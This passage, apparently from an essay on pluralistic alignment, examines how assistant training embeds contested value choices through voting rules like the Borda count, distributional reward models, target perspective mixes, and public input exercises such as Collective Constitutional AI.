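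Neutrality is easiest when the user wants a description. A summary of the abortion dispute can present several views without choosing among them. A parent deciding whether to let a nine-year-old walk to school alone can also get a balanced answer, but may then ask what the assistant would do. The assistant can ask about the road and the child, but if the facts don't settle the question, it has to favour safety or independence, or withhold the advice the parent asked for.

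## Whether pluralistic alignment removes the value choice or moves it

A developer that doesn't want to choose between safety and independence for every parent could try to build an assistant that serves parents who favor either one. Pluralistic alignment takes this approach, designing AI systems to serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set of values. It is also the most promising way to keep disputed value choices separate from the rest of helpfulness training. If every disputed choice were in a published list of views, a setting that users control or an openly chosen voting rule, outsiders could inspect and replace it without redoing the rest of the training.

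### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable. A steerable model adopts whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of thought. A distributional model gives each answer as often as some population would.

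| Form | What a parent asking about the walk to school would get | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The case for letting the child go alone, for sending a friend along and for waiting | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Advice that fits the parent's stated outlook, such as putting independence first | Which outlooks the assistant may adopt |
| Distributional | "Yes" 60% of the time, if 60% of the population would say yes | Which population to match |

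Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. A developer may add limits, for instance on safety. One way to apply the definition is to survey people and set a minimum level of support, but someone has to choose that minimum, just as someone has to decide which groups count as sides in Stray's test. The definition may also count a false belief as reasonable if enough people hold it, such as the belief that abortion causes breast cancer. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

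*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for directly training a single small model to present several perspectives. But a better training method doesn't help anyone decide which perspectives belong in the answer.

Steerable models raise a similar question about which values to allow, since few developers would let users steer an assistant towards racial hatred. Group labels also hide differences within each group, so a devout Catholic who asks for a Catholic view of the walk to school may get a stereotype that many Catholics would reject.

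Distributional pluralism makes most sense for researchers who want to simulate a survey. It suits advice badly, because a parent might get "no" on Monday and "yes" on Tuesday to the same question, regardless of what that parent cares about. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues don't recommend any one form of pluralism for every purpose, and they note that one model may be unable to satisfy all of them. For example, a model that always lists every view can't also give single answers in the proportions of a population.

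### Whether training leaves other views within reach

Containment depends heavily on how well customers can steer the model. A customer who replaces the developer's values needs a model that can follow the new ones, and helpfulness training may weaken that ability.

In an early test reported in the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues put survey questions to several families of models before and after alignment training. They compared the spread of answers with that of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. With training, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.43 to 0.56 for the smaller Llama 2, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. Pretrained models may do well on this measure partly because their answers are spread widely. Such a model will look closer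 to a divided population than one that always gives the same answer, even if its answers carry no information about that population.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether models can adapt to the people they serve. Models saw a few examples from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and had to predict the next one. Ordinary instruction training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Some of the losses were small. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, for example, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. On tests of general ability, where each question has one correct answer, the same training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

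The researchers then trained pretrained models further on data from more than 40 sources in which many different answers are valid. On new multiple-choice tasks, these models matched the accuracy of the original models in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. Whether training after pretraining causes the loss therefore depends on what developers train for.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated the effect of one-sided training. They used everyday decisions with two possible actions, one for each end of a cultural scale, such as the scale from individualism to collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained copies of three models towards each end. Supervised fine-tuning soon made the models choose the end they were trained towards on nearly all new questions, including those on topics absent from training.

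A one-sided default need not prevent containment if users can override it. But as training went on, the models also became worse at taking the other side when the researchers explicitly told them to. Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer tell which action matched the requested view, and outright refusal explains only a small share. A model trained hard towards individualism could therefore fail to follow a customer's collectivist principles, however clearly the customer wrote them.

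Dierking and colleagues largely reversed the damage in Llama models that had almost entirely lost the ability to follow instructions for the other side. They briefly trained the models to recognise which action expressed which view. The models then followed instructions for both sides on more than 90% of new questions, while mostly keeping their trained default. The recognition questions resembled the steering instructions, so part of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task.

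The training data in this experiment always favored one side, unlike the data for a commercial assistant. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in an ordinary comparison usually express much the same values, so training on such comparisons should push a model far less toward any one view. Still, a developer who promises that customers can replace the default values should test whether the finished model can follow the new ones.

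The training stage that most narrows a model's output may also vary. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely models' word choices branch as they write. The effect of each stage depended on the training recipe and model size, and direct preference optimization and PPO narrowed the choices by similar amounts after supervised fine-tuning. Because a model can phrase the same view in many ways, this measure doesn't show how varied its opinions are.

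### Setting the mix on purpose

A developer can also train a model to match a chosen spread of answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the percentages of Americans who gave each answer to survey questions. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. How well the training carried over to new topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics. As a side effect, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

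Dierking and colleagues propose a method that keeps ordinary preference tuning but adds a penalty when the model's mix of perspectives strays from a target. Let $p(s)$ be how often the model would express perspective $s$ after ordinary training, and $t(s)$ how often the developer wants it to. In the idealised solution, the new frequency is

$$p^*(s)\;\propto\; p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,t(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which matches it exactly. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 and ordinary training turned this into 98 to 2, as in the earlier calculation. If the developer sets a target of 60 to 40, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives about 90 to 10, and an $\alpha$ of 0.9 gives about 68 to 32.

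Dierking and colleagues also prove that the target changes only how often each perspective appears. Among answers that express the same perspective, the relative frequencies are the same as under ordinary training. This result comes closer than any other in this research to a mathematical version of containment. The contested choice goes into $t$, which anyone could read and replace, while the reward model still scores clear answers above muddled ones within each perspective.

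The proof assumes that every answer belongs to exactly one perspective. In practice, one judge model flags which requests involve a disputed value, and another places each answer on a scale between two opposing views. Two answers that both tell the parent "yes" may differ in whether they begin with the child's growing independence or the danger of the road, and the reward model would rank them as before. The method has had only a preliminary test, in two settings with one small model. It moved the mix closer to the target in that test.

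The developer still has to choose the target $t$. The target would differ depending on whether it reflected the opinions of all adults, parents or the assistant's users. A developer could also aim for equal shares, which would give a view held by 5% of people as much space as one held by 95%.

### How training already counts votes

A developer who sets no target still combines people's preferences by some rule. Suppose a hundred parents rank three answers to the question about the nine-year-old: (A) the child can walk alone, (B) an older friend should go along, or (C) the child should wait a year or two. Fifty-one parents rank them A, B, C, and the other forty-nine rank them B, C, A.

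Under majority rule, an answer wins if it beats each of the others in a direct vote. The Borda count instead gives an answer 2 points for each voter who ranks it first, 1 for each who ranks it second and none for each who ranks it third.

| Answer | Direct votes | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| A: walk alone | Beats B and C, each by 51 to 49 | 51 × 2 = 102 |
| B: walk with a friend | Loses to A, beats C by 100 to 0 | 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149 |
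| C: wait | Loses to both | 49 × 1 = 49 |

On the same hundred ballots, A wins under majority rule and B wins the Borda count by 149 to 102. Someone who thinks most parents should get their first choice will prefer A, and someone who wants an answer that nobody ranks last will prefer B, though they can both count the ballots correctly.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that ordinary preference learning ranks answers as a Borda count would. The paper studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's values or income. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to each answer, subject to a small penalty on extreme scores.

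If the parents judged every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores would put B about 0.71 points above A and C about 0.80 points below A. The reward model would predict that 67% of parents prefer B to A, although 51% prefer A. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that was equally likely to give A or B before training would give B about 1,200 times as often as A afterward.

Real reward models don't meet these conditions. They score every answer with the same parameters, so correcting one score may disturb another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score an answer below one that every annotator liked less. The Borda result is therefore a guide to what training tends towards, but a particular reward model may behave differently.

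Small technical decisions can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a single majority label before training. The result then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes the winner from B to A.

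The result also depends on which answers are included. If the model that generates answers never produces C, parents compare only A and B, and A wins by 51 to 49. Including C makes B the winner, even though no parent ranks C first. Adding several paraphrases of one answer can also change the scores of others, and language models produce paraphrases all the time. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many similar answers, but a developer using it has to define when two answers count as similar.

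Annotators who understood the rule could exploit it. Suppose the fifty-one parents who favour A ranked B last, even though they like C least. The Borda totals would then be 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, so A would win.

Votes also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. The majority's preference wins even though mentioning the grant would do more good overall, much as the majority's headache answer could do more total harm.

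Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably identify, from comparisons alone, the answer that does the most good on average. Better information about how strongly people feel would help the students who need the grant, but someone would still have to decide how to use it. The researchers warn that favoring whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous, because fanatics also have strong feelings.

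### The case for choosing a rule openly

Social choice theory is the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship, where one person's ranking always prevails, can turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting four conditions. The rule must work for any set of ballots, produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options by looking only at how people rank those two. Anyone who combines preferences without a dictator therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. The Borda count gives up the last one, because the presence of C can change whether A ranks above B.

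In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory openly and decide deliberately who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and the winner depends on how the rankings are combined. C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. B wins under ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle of majority preferences by dropping the narrowest majority.

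One of their proposals is to have a jury, rather than a single annotator, rank the answers to each request, and to combine the rankings with an explicit formula before training the reward model on them. They expect an open procedure to be fairer, catch more mistakes and win wider acceptance. These are empirical claims, for which they offer a research agenda more than a test. Their central point, which doesn't depend on those benefits, is that a developer who doesn't choose a voting rule still ends up using one. Such a developer will probably struggle to defend a rule it didn't know it was using.

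### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the headache example, an ordinary reward model would give answer A one middling score, while this model could record that the answer pleases seven annotators and worries three.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's early data, which mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish them. The predicted ranges were wider, relative to the differences between answers, with both kinds of data than with either alone, so the model had detected an unlabelled conflict between them.

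The researchers then judged each answer by the bottom of its range instead of the middle. They tested this on pairs of replies to requests designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25% of cases. One version of the new model did so in 32% when it used average scores, but in only 13% when it used the bottom of the range. That version agreed with people about which harmless answers were more helpful 66% of the time, against 68% for the ordinary model.

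Someone has to decide how far down the range of scores to look. Using the average favours answers that do well overall, while using the bottom of the range favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes. Most people would probably accept a cautious setting, near the bottom, for requests about weapons. For a summary of the abortion dispute, the same setting could give the most easily offended readers a veto, as Stray's test can.

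The width of the range also needs a standard from outside the comparisons. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show that if a reward model doubles every average score and every spread, it predicts exactly the same choices between pairs, so the choices can't determine which version is right. They solve this by labelling whether each answer passes a low and a high threshold of quality. The labels come from another reward model or a judge model, so they reflect that model's standards of quality.

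### Models fitted to each user

A developer could also give different people different models. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort annotators into groups and train a reward model for each group. Other methods use a few choices from each user to estimate their position in a shared space of preferences. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies such personalisation as a kind of steerable pluralism.

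In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) summarised the values behind each person's judgements and grouped people with similar values. These groups predicted people's judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups. This is a good reason not to give someone a "conservative" or "Brazilian" assistant based on a profile. A user's values are also more sensitive than their nationality, so a company that records those values has to decide how long to keep the records and who may see them.

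Personalisation, like asking users what they want, doesn't settle what their preferences must not override, such as a child's safety on a dangerous road. Halpern and colleagues also report calls to restrict personalisation because it may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Kazeev and Phan's minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are one possible restriction.

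### Asking the public

A developer that has to choose a floor, a target or a set of principles can ask the people affected to help. In 2023 Anthropic tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative of the population, used an online platform called Polis to propose rules for an assistant and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept those with broad support across groups of like-minded voters, and turned them into a constitution.

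About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. A small model trained on it showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and the two performed about equally well on language and mathematics. Public input can therefore change a model without making it less useful.

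The selection rule limits how much such an exercise can settle about contested values, because statements that divided the groups didn't become principles. The constitution therefore mostly records what people already agreed on. It might include principles about being impartial and protecting children, but a judge model would still have to decide what those principles imply for the walk to school.

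In OpenAI's collective alignment work, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from several countries instead ranked possible replies to value-laden requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with those implied by its Model Spec and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, it revised some passages and postponed or rejected other changes. Participants could influence the document, but OpenAI decided which of their objections to accept.

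The form of the question may matter as much as the choice of participants. Someone might vote for the principle that assistants should never flatter users and then prefer the flattering reply when comparing two answers. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) note that the PRISM participants' preferences in conversation differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. A developer who finds such a gap has to decide whether people's principles or their choices better express their values.

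Rodemann and colleagues also stress that a larger sample doesn't correct a skewed one. If people who distrust AI refuse to take part, a survey of a million volunteers will miss their views just as a survey of a thousand does. They would rather align AI to explicit axioms, because they think people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. Axioms are easier for anyone to inspect than a million votes, but for the walk to school, somebody would have to write one about how much danger a child's independence is worth, and parents would disagree about it for the same reasons as before.

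### What philosophers say about managing values

Philosophers who reject the value-free ideal still have to say which values may influence science, and their main answers closely match the options developers have.

One answer is transparency. If scientists state the value judgements behind a result, readers with other values can allow for them. Publishing an assistant's constitution or voting rule lets its users do the same. This takes the developer little effort but leaves a lot of work to the reader. A parent who reads that the assistant "leans towards caution" still can't tell how its advice would have differed without that leaning. Transparency is more useful when readers can also change the judgement, as they could with a target mix or a steering instruction.

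Andrew Schroeder and Kristen Intemann appeal to democracy instead. Schroeder holds that scientists who inform public decisions should generally rely on the public's values, not their own. Intemann thinks value judgements are legitimate when they serve research aims that have democratic endorsement. Public input exercises rest on much the same reasoning. Schroeder would first screen out values that have no place in a democracy, such as racist ones. This screening resembles a developer's decision about which perspectives an assistant may adopt.

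A democratic answer needs a public to consult, and that public is harder to identify for an assistant than for a national health agency. American voters can endorse the aims of American research, but an assistant trained on their values may also advise parents in Brazil and India. A company could consult each country separately, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues found large differences within countries, so every national answer would still leave many people in the minority.

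Longino argues that science becomes more objective when a community has public places for criticism, changes its mind in response, shares standards that critics can appeal to, and gives people with different outlooks a roughly equal hearing. A company can't meet these conditions just by publishing a document. OpenAI's 2025 exercise gave people a place to object and led to some changes, but outside critics can't require the company to answer an objection. They also seldom see the comparisons and reward models, so they may not know what to object to.

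Longino's approach suits disputes that no vote can settle fairly. If fifty-one parents outvote forty-nine, the losing side learns only that it is smaller. When the developer has to publish its reasons for choosing option A and reply to critics, someone may point out that option B satisfies nearly everyone. But discussion takes time, and an assistant needs a default answer in the meantime.

### Procedures and the values behind them

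One could object that all these procedures move the dispute without settling it. People who disagree about children's independence may also disagree about who should vote on it, and each voting rule favours some values over others. Conitzer and colleagues raise this problem. Democracies normally count every ballot equally, but a developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who copied one another's opinions. They leave open whether the norms of democratic voting apply to AI at all.

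In the walk-to-school example, a developer could count all adults' votes equally, count only parents' votes, or give extra weight to people who study road accidents. The nine-year-old takes the risk but would have no vote under any of these plans. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for small children, but a representative who cares most about safety would vote differently from one who cares most about freedom. If the developer held another vote to choose between the plans, it would need a rule for counting that vote too.

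The objection correctly rules out the idea that a voting rule could make training value-free, but moving a choice can still improve it. Disputes over procedure are often easier to live with than disputes over outcomes. Many people who would never agree about abortion accept losing an election, because they had a vote and expect another. Parents who disagree with an assistant's default can argue with a published rule, check whether the company followed it and propose a different one. They can do none of this when the default comes from whichever contractor happened to label the comparison.

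The gain is smaller for people who had no part in the procedure. Someone in a country the company never sampled still hasn't been consulted, and may find it harder to complain about a rule that has the public's approval. Being able to steer the model or choose another assistant may help that person more than a larger survey of Americans would.

Openness also helps only with choices that someone has noticed. Even if a company published its constitution, target mix and voting rule, and outsiders examined all three carefully, the winner on the parents' ballots would still depend on whether the answer generator offered C. To check the company's claim that it had contained its contested choices, an auditor would also need the candidate answers, the rules for ties and majority labels, and the instructions to the judge models, and would have to vary each one to see which answers change.
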